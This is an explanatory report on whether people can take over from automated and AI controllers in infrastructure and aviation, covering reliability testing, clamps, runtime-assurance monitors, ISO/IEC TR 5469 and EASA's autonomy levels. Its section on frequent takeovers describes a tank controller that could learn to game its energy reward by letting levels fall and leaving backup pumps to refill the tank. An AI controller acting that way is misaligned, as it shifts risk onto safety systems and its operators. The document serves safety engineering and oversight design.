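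The co-pilot at the controls responded at once, and 11 seconds later the other co-pilot said they had lost the airspeed readings. In a driving experiment, this would have counted as a fast takeover, but the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. In less than a minute it had left its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly normally. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

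The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He hadn't seen how the problem developed and couldn't diagnose it either. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

The BEA's findings fit much of Bainbridge's argument. In the previous six months, the co-pilot at the controls had flown 368 hours but logged only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly manually at high altitude, where a small change in the aircraft's angle can bring it close to a stall. They had practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning.

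But the pilots had never had this skill, so this was partly a gap in training rather than the erosion that Bainbridge described. The cockpit also gave the crew poor information. The displays did not show that the computers had found the airspeeds inconsistent. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speeds were too low for the system to treat its readings as valid. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. This poor information might have confused better-practised pilots too.

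One accident also can't show how often takeovers fail. In earlier incidents, other crews had lost their airspeed readings without straying far from their flight path, so the airline, Airbus and the authorities considered the risk under control. But many of those crews had not followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and the good outcomes hid this weakness in the plan for handing over control.

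### Skill loss among users of AI

The evidence about AI in control rooms contains more warnings than measurements. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, but they do not estimate how quickly this happens.

Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) similarly predicts more boredom, fatigue and skill loss among Swedish train drivers who stay in the cab to supervise automatic driving. The prediction comes from a desk analysis, which didn't test whether drivers had become worse. In a simulation the same project ran in the Netherlands, automatic trains increased traffic controllers' workload because the trains' information didn't fit the controllers' existing systems and procedures.

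The practice that operators lose under AI control is easy to estimate. Operators at the Yokkaichi chemical plant used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, or roughly 35,000 times a year. AI has routinely controlled the valves for more than four years, so operators hired during that time may never have controlled them manually for long. The plant could find out how much this matters by having operators run its simulator without the AI and comparing their results with records of manual control.

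### Keeping people ready

Simulator training is the obvious reply to Bainbridge, and it lets people practise failures that would be too dangerous to create in real equipment. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but practising fast reactions requires a realistic one. The main weakness of simulator training is the lack of surprise. The BEA found that pilots were more or less familiar with the failures in their exercises, so they didn't experience the shock of a real one. Simulators also can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies and giving trainees unexpected events.

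Regular manual operation provides more realistic practice, and Bainbridge suggested a short period of it in every shift. At Sugarloaf, where the optimiser saves about $200,000 a year, letting operators choose the pumps one day a month would cost around $6,600 a year in lost savings. Airline pilots can't practise stalls with passengers on board, so the BEA recommended regular, mandatory exercises in handling stalls, including at high altitude.

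Hands-on practice of normal operation won't prepare people for every failure. CISA and its partners also recommend teaching staff to check the AI's output against other sources, such as separate sensors or their own senses. An operator who can hear that a pump is running badly is less likely to be misled by a model that rates it healthy.

Another approach is to hand over control earlier and more gradually. A controller that has to keep speeding up a pump to maintain the same flow could alert the operator weeks before the motor reaches its limit. It could then return one pump to manual control while still running the others. This gives the operator time to understand the plant's condition, but it works only for faults that develop slowly, unlike the sudden failure of Air France 447's speed readings.

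A gradual handover can also be dangerous if nobody notices it. CISA and its partners want AI to "fail gracefully" without disrupting critical operations, whereas Bainbridge thought automatic systems should fail obviously, because a slow decline is hard to detect. Both aims can be met if the controller keeps the process steady while an alarm alerts operators to the failure.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) warn in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that the usual remedies, including training, procedures and more automation, can worsen the problem they are meant to solve. An extra alarm, for example, helps an operator who has missed a fault but may distract one who is already dealing with it. A utility should therefore test a remedy in a realistic takeover before relying on it.

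### The UK flight-planning failure

People can notice a failure immediately and know how to do the work by hand, but still be unable to take over from the machine. This happened on 28 August 2023, when the system that prepares flight plans for UK air traffic controllers shut down. The system did not use AI.

The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traced the failure to a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software was looking for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace. It found the code DVL, for Deauville in France, and checked it against the airline's original plan, where DVL also meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software calculated that the flight would leave the UK before it arrived, treated the data as corrupt and shut down to keep it from reaching controllers.

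The backup then received the same plan, ran the same software and shut down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. This was a common-cause failure, and a learned controller backed up by an identical copy would have the same weakness.

The shutdown protected the aircraft. Controllers had up to four hours of stored flight data, and the panel found no reported safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure. But staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the automatic system processed around 800 in a busy hour. They also had to update flights already in the air first. Managers cut traffic to 360 flights an hour, and eventually to 30. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

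Staff took hours to understand the fault. The on-call engineer needed an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart. Restarting didn't help, because another system kept sending the same flight plan. Staff contacted the manufacturer more than four hours after the failure began, and its engineers estimate they found the solution within 30 minutes.

NATS (En Route), which runs the system, estimated that about 200 extra staff, costing £10.75 million a year, could provide 80 per cent of the automatic capacity during the busiest seven months. On cost alone, hiring them could be worthwhile if it prevented one such failure every seven to nine years. But the company expected this much manual typing to introduce more errors, and the panel agreed that neither safety nor cost justified the extra staff.

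The panel thought the software should have set the problem plan aside and continued with the others. The company objected that the software couldn't determine whether one plan or many were faulty. A possible compromise would be to set aside the first bad plan but shut down if several more followed. The engineers would have had to redesign the queue to allow this, because the fault stopped the software from finishing the checks that would have removed the plan.

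### When a person can take over

"A human can always take over" is true only if several conditions hold together. The table gives a substitute for each one that fails.

| Condition | What can replace it |
|---|---|
| The person learns of the failure, even if the AI doesn't report it | An independent monitor that acts automatically |
| Even a slow takeover fits within the time available | An automatic move to a safe state or, if there isn't one, an automatic fallback controller |
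| The person has recently practised the task in similar conditions | Automatic control that keeps the process steady while a better-prepared person takes over |
| There are enough people to do the machine's work | Storage, lower demand or a backup with different software |
| Instruments and controls work without the AI | Separate instruments and controls, or automatic shutdown |

A water utility with a full tank and practised operators can often meet all these conditions. An airline can meet them for many failures, but its pilots may still need automation to keep the aircraft stable while they work out what has happened. Grid operators can't meet the time condition during a collapse that lasts seconds, so they have to make their main decisions beforehand, when they set the limits for automatic equipment.

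Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, draw on standards and crisis research to reach a similar position. They would let AI balance grid loads within milliseconds without human involvement, if engineers build in safeguards, but would require human approval for high-consequence decisions such as restoring service. They offer a framework rather than measurements, so a grid operator would still have to measure how long its own staff need to take over.

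Bainbridge argued that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

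## Hard limits and independent protection around an AI controller

Where people can't take over in time, an automatic system has to keep the process safe, and its operators need evidence that it will. Running the AI controller for a while and counting its failures can provide that evidence for failures that happen every few months, but for rare failures the trial could need to run longer than the plant's operating life.

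### What a clean trial proves

Suppose a controller fails at random, at an average rate of λ times an hour. Its chance of getting through *n* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*n*). If the true rate were high enough to push that chance below 5 per cent, a clean trial would be a surprise, so engineers can rule out such rates with 95 per cent confidence. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one at which e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, or

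λ = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

A year has 8,760 hours, so a year without a failure only supports a claim that the failure rate is at most about 3 per 10,000 hours, or three a year. Supporting a claim of one failure per million hours takes 3 million hours without a failure, or about 340 years, and a single failure raises that to about 540 years. Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours, would take 340,000 years to support.

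Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give the rule of thumb that if engineers know only that a program has run for a year without failing, it has about an even chance of getting through the next year. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, don't remove the need for excessive testing.

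IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He worries that standards won't require this, so engineers who merely follow them may miss chances to reduce risk. A water utility could support a more modest claim, such as one failure per 10,000 hours, with about three and a half years of operation without a failure.

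### Fleets, simulators and second versions

A fleet of a thousand pumping stations with the same controller would accumulate 3 million operating hours in about four months. But the 3/*n* rule assumes that those hours are a fair sample of future conditions. If all the stations are in one region and the four months are a dry summer, the hours all come from the same dry summer and include no winter storms. An update to the software also restarts the count, unless engineers can show that the change doesn't matter.

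Waymo's fleet has driven 270 million miles without a human driver. For any kind of crash that never happened in those miles, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one per 90 million miles. That limit applies to the mix of roads and software versions in the record, and is weak evidence of how the next version will handle a newly closed freeway lane.

A simulator can produce millions of hours of operation overnight, and testers can make difficult conditions more common than they are in reality. If storms make up 1 per cent of real hours and half of the simulated ones, the controller runs through 50 times as many storm hours for the same computing time. The resulting bound applies only to failures in the simulator, so simulation is better for finding failures than for proving that none remain in the real system. The research factory's learned heating controller, for instance, saved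 money in simulation but not in the real building.

Another idea is to run two separately developed controllers and act only when they agree. If each gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 decisions, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in a million. But if a tenth of one controller's errors also occur in the other, both will be wrong once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can assume independence. Testing for it would mean watching for joint failures, which takes as long as testing a single system to the same standard.

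### Clamps and shutdowns

Engineers can let a complex controller act only within limits that a simple mechanism enforces, instead of trying to prove that the controller is reliable. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, favors an architecture that can tolerate a failure safely over one that relies only on improving the AI.

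The simplest limit is a clamp, a few lines of code between the AI and the equipment. Suppose a pump may run at 40 to 90 per cent of full speed, and its speed may change by at most 5 percentage points a minute. The pump is running at 70 per cent, and the AI requests 95. The range clamp reduces the request to 90, and the rate clamp then reduces it to 75. An engineer can test this code completely without knowing how the AI works.

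A clamp on commands doesn't guarantee a safe plant, though. Running a pump at 75 per cent is harmless when the tank is half full but causes an overflow when it is nearly full. TR 5469 warns that fixed bounds on output are usually unsuitable where the process responds slowly, because the danger comes from the state of the process and a corrected command may arrive too late. Bounds that leave the AI almost no choice also remove the reason for buying it, since it ends up behaving like the limiter.

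A separate shutdown system responds to the state of the plant instead, and it changes the arithmetic of testing. Suppose a controller has run for one year without a dangerous failure, so engineers can claim no more than about three a year. They then test the shutdown system 3,000 times without a failure. The same 3/*n* rule, with demands in place of hours, supports a claim that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands. If the two fail independently, an accident requires both failures:

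3 per year × 1/1,000 = 0.003 per year,

or about one accident in 330 years. That is better than one in a million hours. At ten tests an hour, the 3,000 tests take 300 hours, so the whole programme takes little more than a year instead of 340. (Each bound holds with 95 per cent confidence, so engineers can be at least 90 per cent confident in both.)

The saving is only possible because the shutdown system has a simple job that engineers can test quickly. The test demands have to resemble real ones, and the calculation is invalid if one fault can disable both systems. Shutting down also has to be safe, so the method can't be used for an aircraft in flight.

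### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance keeps the process running by switching to a simpler controller. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the basic design, called Simplex, in the 1990s. It has three parts:

- a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify
- a simple backup controller, which performs less well but which engineers understand thoroughly
- a monitor, which decides which of the two is in charge

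Sha's real-world example was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal flight-control software has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. ASTM F3269, a standard practice first published in 2017 for drones, describes a similar arrangement for aircraft functions that are too complex to certify in the usual way.

The hard part is deciding when to switch. The monitor must switch while the backup can still keep the plant safe, even if the complex controller does the worst thing it can until then. Engineers therefore work backwards from the backup's abilities to find the last safe moment. For processes with many interacting variables, TR 5469 points to barrier functions, formulas that mark the edge of the region the process can be kept within.

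Some monitors check the AI's inputs for conditions unlike its training data. This is difficult because each reading can be normal while the combination is new. For example, the records may include many cold nights and many periods of high water demand, but never both at once. If the monitor is itself a learned model, engineers need to show that it doesn't fail in the same conditions as the controller.

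*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) applies the idea to road vehicles with a monitor called FAME, which is meant to detect when the AI has failed and then trigger a safe state. Engineers could then use the monitor as the basis for much of their safety case under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. This division of work is sensible, but the monitor's task is difficult because a failure to recognise a pedestrian produces no signal as clear as a falling water level.

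### A tank with a monitor

Suppose a town's water tank must always hold at least 300 cubic metres (m³) for firefighting. An AI controller decides when to refill it, favouring times when electricity is cheap. The town uses at most 200 m³ an hour. If the AI malfunctions, a monitor can switch on backup pumps, which take 30 minutes to start.

In the worst case, the AI sends the tank no water at all during those 30 minutes. The town would then draw 200 × 0.5 = 100 m³ before the backup pumps deliver anything, so the monitor must take over at

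300 + 100 = 400 m³.

This calculation doesn't depend on the AI. The tank would keep its 300 m³ whether the controller were a neural network, a language model or a random number generator, so the utility could replace the AI without repeating the analysis.

Suppose a main bursts and demand reaches 300 m³ an hour. The monitor takes over when the tank falls to 400 m³. By the time the backup pumps start, the town has drawn another 150 m³, leaving 250 m³. The monitor worked as designed, and the AI may have too, but the engineers' assumption about demand was wrong. If the backup pumps can supply only 200 m³ an hour, the tank keeps falling by 100 m³ an hour and runs dry two and a half hours later.

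A real design would also allow for errors in the level gauge and for the time between readings. The table adds both, with a gauge error of up to 10 m³ and a reading every three minutes.

| Assumptions | Takeover level |
|---|---|
| Demand up to 200 m³/h, 30-minute start, perfect readings | 400 m³ |
| The same, with gauge error and delayed readings | 420 m³ |
| Demand up to 300 m³/h, with gauge error and delayed readings | 475 m³ |
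| The same, but backup pumps that start in 10 minutes | 375 m³ |

If the slow backup pumps have to cover a burst main, a 1,000 m³ tank leaves the AI 525 m³ to work with. Faster backup pumps would raise that to 625 m³. Improving the simple part of the system can therefore give the AI more freedom without requiring more trust in it.

The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it handed back control as soon as the level rose above 475 m³, control could switch back and forth every few minutes. Waiting until the tank reaches 600 m³ would prevent this and give staff time to find out why the monitor took over.

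### How TR 5469 classifies AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), notes that mature functional safety standards don't deal with AI and that some forbid it. The report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for equipment that AI controls, and AI used to design safety functions. It includes an example classification with six usage levels, which the right-hand column applies to the pumping station.

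| Level | Use of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, able to make its decisions automatically | A neural network that decides when to trip a pump |
| A2 | In a safety-related system, without making its decisions automatically | A model that checks whether the trip's sensor is healthy |
| B1 | Only during development, where the resulting function can decide automatically | A program that derives the trip's logic from data |
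| B2 | Only during development, where no automatic decision is possible | A tool that suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An optimiser that changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough to have no effect on it | A forecaster that only receives a copy of the readings |

The report combines these levels with three classes of technology. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing, and nobody yet knows adequate methods for Class III. A simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer can check may be Class I, while a deep neural network is more likely to be Class II or III.

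For Class III, the report identifies no adequate way to reduce the risk at any level from A1 to C. That leaves level D, where existing safety methods are enough because the AI can't affect the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which the report's scheme allows a system to keep learning while in use. A plant that wanted to retrain its networks every day, as Google's cooling controller BCOOLER did, would therefore need to keep its safety functions well separated from the AI, with hard limits and independent shutdowns to make that separation credible.

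Levels C and D are easy to confuse. If a pump optimiser lets the tank run low more often, the trip has to act more often, and the report gives this kind of change as its example of level C. The optimiser may still look like level D because it can't reach the trip's wiring. The failure forecaster could move from D to C without any change to its software if the utility stops testing the trip because the forecaster rates it healthy. The forecast would then affect whether the trip works.

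TR 5469 describes methods but doesn't impose requirements. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to impose them. The first part is subtitled "Requirements", and engineers should use it with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from Germany's standards institute, DIN. The third part contains examples. According to the British standards body BSI, a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series. The listing for the third part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows a committee draft, on which comments closed on 11 April 2026. A utility can use the drafts to anticipate what assessors may want, but it can't yet claim to comply with a finished specification.

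### What a proof covers

Formal verification mathematically proves that a design has a stated property for every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody has tested. Its best-known application to neural networks is in aircraft collision avoidance.

ACAS X is a family of systems, developed for the FAA, that warn of possible collisions and advise how to avoid them. Its designers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move in an encounter and assigned penalties to collisions and needless alerts. A computer calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. The version for drones, ACAS Xu, needed a table gigabytes in size, too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table, which cut the storage about a thousandfold.

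The networks created a new risk because they might give bad advice in situations between those the researchers had tested. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Testing every combination of 1,000 values for each would take 10¹⁵ runs, or about 32 years at a million runs a second, and would still leave the values in between untested.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a program that could check whole regions of inputs at once. Each of the 300 units in a network either passes on its input or outputs zero. For any given combination of these unit states, the network reduces to a linear formula that a computer can check exactly. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so Reluplex rules out large groups of them without examining each one. The researchers checked, for example, whether the network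 would never advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is nearby, directly ahead and approaching. They proved several such properties and found inputs that violated others.

Even a complete proof of this kind covers only the properties that somebody thought to write down. It doesn't show that the sensors measured the distance correctly, that the drone can turn as fast as the advice requires, or that a series of individually reasonable instructions keeps two aircraft apart. Proofs may also treat numbers as exact when the aircraft's computer rounds them. Because of gaps like these, aviation authorities also want evidence about the training process, which they call learning assurance.

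The table itself could also be wrong. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere worked out when advice to climb or descend would keep two aircraft apart, given assumptions about how quickly pilots respond and how sharply aircraft climb. In some situations, the advice in a version of the ACAS X table did not meet their safety conditions. A network that copied the table perfectly would have given the same advice. A safe aircraft therefore needs proof that the network matches the table and separate proof that the table is safe.

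Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study how to allow for doubt in claims that a system is dependable. Suppose engineers have proved that a shutdown system always works, and are 99 per cent sure that the proof's assumptions match the real plant. In the worst case, the system never works if those assumptions are wrong, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as 1 in 100. To lower that figure, the engineers would need to check the assumptions rather than improve the proof, for example by measuring how long the backup pumps take to start.

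Formal verification seems most useful for the simple parts of a system. The tank's monitor only compares two numbers, so engineers can prove almost everything about it. Collision-avoidance researchers have proposed a mixed design that is, in effect, runtime assurance. It keeps part of the original table on board as a backup for situations where they can't prove that the networks match it.

### Shared sensors

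The calculation of one accident in 330 years assumed that the controller and the shutdown fail independently. Suppose both use the same level gauge, and once every 10 years it sticks at a normal reading while the tank drains. The AI does not start the pump, and the monitor does not take over. The tank now runs low about once a decade, and further testing of the monitor's software would not reduce that rate.

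A second gauge that works on a different principle would help if it feeds the monitor and not only the AI. Separate sensors do not guarantee protection, as Taum Sauk showed. The backup also needs to be able to act independently of the main system. Backup pumps on the same power line as the main pumps will not protect the tank from a power cut. At Sugarloaf, one PLC both runs the pumps and trips them.

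### Limits that are hard to write down

A tank is an easy case because a single number defines the dangerous condition. Limits are harder to specify for some other systems. Building managers struggled to list all of the limits for BCOOLER, and a Waymo car may have to recognize a row of cones as a limit.

Dai and colleagues reject the idea of enforcing a limit such as "never cut off the hospital" through a language-model agent's instructions, because a model may not follow its prompt, and training penalties discourage a bad action without preventing it. The utility could instead give the valve controller a list of valves that it must never close on the agent's command. This is enforceable but crude, because it fails if closing two permitted valves together would cut off the hospital, or if somebody lays a new pipe and doesn't update the list. Sharma and Pursiainen argue more generally that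 infrastructure crises tend to exceed what anyone modelled in advance, and this applies to the limits as well as to the AI.

### Frequent takeovers

A protection system that fails once in 1,000 demands will fail about once in 1,000 years if it has to act once a year, but about once a year if it has to act three times a day. A bad controller makes the protection act more often than a good one does, so the same limits are less safe around it, even if the protection is equally reliable on each demand.

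Training can make this worse. If it rewards the tank controller for saving electricity but does not penalize takeovers, the controller may learn to let the level fall every evening and leave the backup pumps to refill the tank. Engineers can lower the reward each time a takeover occurs, and withdraw the AI's authority if takeovers exceed a set number a month. A rising count is also a useful warning that the controller may be operating in conditions different from those it was trained in.

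Taking control away from an AI can cause harm if the AI was right. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over because the automated car is going unusually slowly, not realizing that it has slowed for black ice. An automatic monitor could make a similar mistake by, for example, starting backup pumps that push water into a main the AI had isolated because of a leak. Widening the limits that trigger a takeover reduces needless takeovers but leaves less time for necessary ones.

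### Many monitors on one network

Limits that are safe at each site may be unsafe in combination, as the protection settings on Spanish power plants were in 2025. If a heatwave drains 100 tanks at once, 100 monitors could start their backup pumps on an already strained grid. The utility could stagger the starts over half an hour, but the town whose pumps start last would draw another 100 m³ while it waited. In the simplest version of the example, that town's monitor would have to take over at 500 m³ instead of 400.

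## What assurance is asked for at each level of autonomy

The tank's monitor works whatever the AI does, so engineers need little evidence about the AI itself. Few systems have such a simple backup. Aviation has one of the most detailed schemes for deciding what evidence to ask for when a system lacks one. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, grades machine-learning systems by how much authority they have, then expects more evidence when a failure could do more harm. EASA does not regulate pumps or power lines, but most of its scheme would fit them.

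EASA set out the scheme in Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, published in March 2024. The paper lists objectives so that manufacturers can prepare for future rules. It isn't law, but it can affect projects because EASA has applied its earlier concept papers to certification through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular design.

### The levels

At level 0, AI collects and analyses information but has no direct interaction with a user and no link to a decision. A program that fills gaps in a water utility's old flow records would be level 0 if nobody used the results to run or maintain the plant. Issue 02 starts at level 1, but EASA includes level 0 in its 2026 description of the scale.

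At level 1, a person makes every decision. Level 1A systems improve the information the person receives. EASA counts predictions as information, so the pump failure forecaster is level 1A. Level 1B systems help the person choose an action, as TenneT's GridOptions does by offering switching schedules.

At level 2, the AI can carry out actions, and the user can intervene in any of them. A 2A system works to a fixed division of tasks, and the user keeps full authority. EASA's example is a system that continues an automatic landing unless the pilot aborts it. A 2B system makes some decisions itself, shares its assessment of the situation with the user, and exchanges tasks with the user as conditions change. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot. A comparable grid assistant might relieve some overloaded lines while the operator handled the rest, and either could pass a line to the other.

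Level 3 gives the AI full authority. At 3A, a person can override it when safety requires, usually after an alert, as an operator supervising a fleet of drones might. BCOOLER, the controller that ran two buildings' chillers, would probably be 3A. At 3B, nobody is involved, as at a pumping station run by a learned controller with no link to a control room.

A system's level is fixed and reflects the most it can do. A scheduler that only advises by day but runs the pumps at night therefore counts as a controller all the time. EASA also tells developers to assume the higher level when in doubt.

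The line between 1B and 2A may well be unclear because Issue 02 is inconsistent. It says users carry out all actions at level 1, but a note allows some automatic action there. It also assigns 2A to systems that automatically carry out a plan the user has chosen. Under the rule about doubt, a pump scheduler that sends its plan to the PLC when the operator clicks "accept" should be 2A. If the plan instead takes effect at midnight unless somebody objects, the AI is also making the decision. That scheduler could be 3A if operators look at it only when an alarm sounds.

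At level 2, the user must be able to intervene in practice. A controller that switches power lines within milliseconds can't be level 2, even if an operator is assigned to supervise it, because nobody could stop an individual action in time.

### The conditions an AI is designed for

EASA asks developers to describe who will use the system, for what tasks and in what conditions. The conditions for the whole system are called its operational domain. The machine-learning part has a more detailed description, the operational design domain (ODD). For the failure forecaster, the operational domain might include the station's range of flows, pump speeds and water temperatures. The ODD would add the sensitivity of the vibration sensor and its position on the pump. A technician who fitted a different sensor would then know to check whether the forecaster still worked.

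The ODD also determines what data developers need, and the amount grows quickly with the number of conditions. If an ODD has six conditions, such as flow and temperature, and engineers divide each into five bands, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. A year of hourly records has 8,760 entries, so at least 43 per cent of the combinations would have no data. Some combinations may be impossible, such as a high flow with every pump off, and engineers can exclude these because EASA allows the range of one condition to depend on another.

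An ODD can be narrower than the operational domain, but then something else has to handle the conditions it leaves out. Suppose a utility trains its tank controller on demand of up to 200 cubic metres an hour, but expects up to 300 when a main bursts. Between 200 and 300, a conventional rule could run the pumps. Above 300, the system could no longer work as designed, and EASA would expect an alarm and a procedure for keeping the operation safe.

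A program can easily check whether demand has passed 200, but recognising an unfamiliar camera image is much harder, as Waymo's trouble with closed lanes suggests. Developers also have little help in defining an operational design domain (ODD). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA gives no further guidance on how to do this, and proposes a tabular format. Without a shared method, two developers could write quite different ODDs for the same pump.

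### Learning assurance

Engineers normally check aviation software by tracing it back to written requirements. They can't do this for a trained model, because its behaviour comes from data. EASA's substitute is learning assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in how a model learns. The process should also show that the model performs well enough on new data and in difficult conditions.

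Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA's version is a W, because developers test the model once after training and again after installing it on the equipment that will run it. For the failure forecaster, the main steps would be:

1. Write the requirements, including the ODD and the quality of data needed.
2. Collect and label the data, then divide them into separate sets for training, tuning and testing.
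3. Choose a type of model and train it.
4. Test the trained model on the test set, including how it responds to small changes in its inputs and to adverse conditions.
5. Convert the model to run on the pumping station's computer.
6. Repeat the tests on the converted model, then check the complete system against the requirements.

The second round of tests is necessary because conversion can change the model. Engineers often round its numbers to save memory. If they stored temperatures from 0 to 100°C in eight bits, adjacent values would be about 0.4°C apart, and the model might not detect that a bearing had warmed by 0.2°C.

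EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the model might perform on new data. One standard way to calculate it uses *n* independent test cases. With a confidence of 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(1/δ)/2*n*).

If the forecaster is wrong in 2 per cent of 10,000 test cases, its true error rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most about 3.2 per cent, which allows a margin of about 1.2 percentage points. This assumes the test cases are a fair sample of the conditions in which the forecaster will be used.

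The limit applies to the average. If storms make up 4 per cent of cases and the forecaster is wrong in half of those but right in all others, its overall error rate is only 2 per cent. EASA therefore suggests looking for the parts of the ODD where errors cluster, then restricting the system's use or adding protection there.

These error rates change how aviation engineers assess safety. Engineers usually calculate failure probabilities for hardware but not for conventional software, where they rely on a strict development process to make errors unlikely enough. If the safety assessment of an AI system is quantitative, EASA asks for a conservative estimate of how often the AI will fail in each way, although it acknowledges that these probabilities are difficult to connect to safety analysis. By the 3/*n* rule, testing alone can't support claims of very low failure rates.

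Issue 02 covers only models that stop learning before approval, so it would exclude a controller that retrained its networks every day, as BCOOLER did. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning either.

### Explanations and records

EASA separates the explanations that users need from those for engineers, regulators and accident investigators. A maintenance planner might need to know only that the pump vibration typical of a pitted bearing has doubled since March. An investigator would want the exact readings, the model version and everything the model produced before the pump broke.

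Users need an explanation in time to act on it. EASA also wants the system to indicate a confidence level for each output, and to check that its inputs, outputs and confidence levels stay within set limits. Users should learn what to do when any of these falls outside its limits.

A good explanation may reduce trust, for example by revealing that the AI is malfunctioning. EASA treats explanations as only one influence on trust, along with experience and reliability. This is sensible, because experiments have found automation bias even among people who received explanations of the AI's output. A utility would still need to test whether its planners reject bad forecasts, even if its AI explains them.

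The organisation operating the AI needs records to check that it is using the system safely, and the developer needs them to find out whether conditions have drifted from the ODD. Investigators need enough detail to reconstruct the order of events and to identify any breakdown in communication between the AI and its user. Recording should start no later than the AI does. For airborne systems, the investigators' data should be stored in memory that can survive a crash.

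Missing records can hide a serious fault, as the unread chip warnings from the helicopter G-REDL showed. A utility that depends on its forecaster's log should check the log for gaps before taking a lack of warnings to mean that nothing is wrong.

### Evidence about people

EASA asks for more evidence about users as the AI's authority increases. For level 1A, it considers existing guidelines for designing displays and controls sufficient. For level 1B, it also asks for explanations that help users judge the AI's suggestions. For level 2, it has written new objectives, partly by adapting older cockpit rules. Depending on the system, the AI may have to request a cross-check, offer alternatives, respond properly when the user rejects a proposal, or detect a user's poor decision in an emergency and help correct it.

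Cockpit designers already had detailed rules on preventing and managing pilots' errors. But EASA found no requirement to consider human factors in the design of air traffic control equipment, so developers have to draw on research guidance.

EASA also wants developers to assess whether users will lose skills, and to provide training and practice to prevent this. It expects more of this at level 2B than at 2A. In 2026 EASA added that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that regulators ask whether the person's role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. A water utility could answer with results from takeover drills and from tests with planted bad recommendations, which would be much stronger evidence than an organisation chart.

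### Monitoring in service

Developers still need evidence after approval. EASA wants them to decide in advance what they will measure, what results they expect and what result will prompt action.

Suppose a utility has 120 pump failures a year and its forecaster is expected to miss 10 per cent of them, or 12. The developer agrees to investigate if it misses more than 20. A forecaster working properly would exceed that threshold by chance in about 1 per cent of years, while one whose miss rate had risen to 25 per cent would exceed it in about 98 per cent. The method works because pumps fail often and the utility can count the misses. It would be useless for a gearbox fracture that occurs once in a decade, so evidence from before approval matters more for rare failures.

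### How severity sets the depth

How thorough this work has to be depends mainly on the system's assurance level, a grade based on the harm a failure could cause, and not on its level of autonomy. For aircraft software, the grades run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would be minor, and E means a failure would have no effect on safety. For each objective, the grade determines whether the developers can leave it out, must meet it, or must meet it and have someone independent of them confirm that they have.

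A model that predicts faults in a helicopter gearbox and displays its forecasts to a maintenance planner is 1A because it can't move anything. But if the operator has dropped the inspections that would catch a cracked gear, a missed fault could kill everyone on board. A learned controller that heats an airport terminal overnight with nobody watching would be 3B, yet if simple limits keep the temperature within a safe range, its worst failure is an uncomfortably cold terminal in the morning. The gearbox model needs much deeper checks of its data and errors, although it has far less authority.

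Issue 02 also limits how dangerous a failure EASA will initially accept. For aircraft, EASA would accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only at grades C and D, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at grade D.

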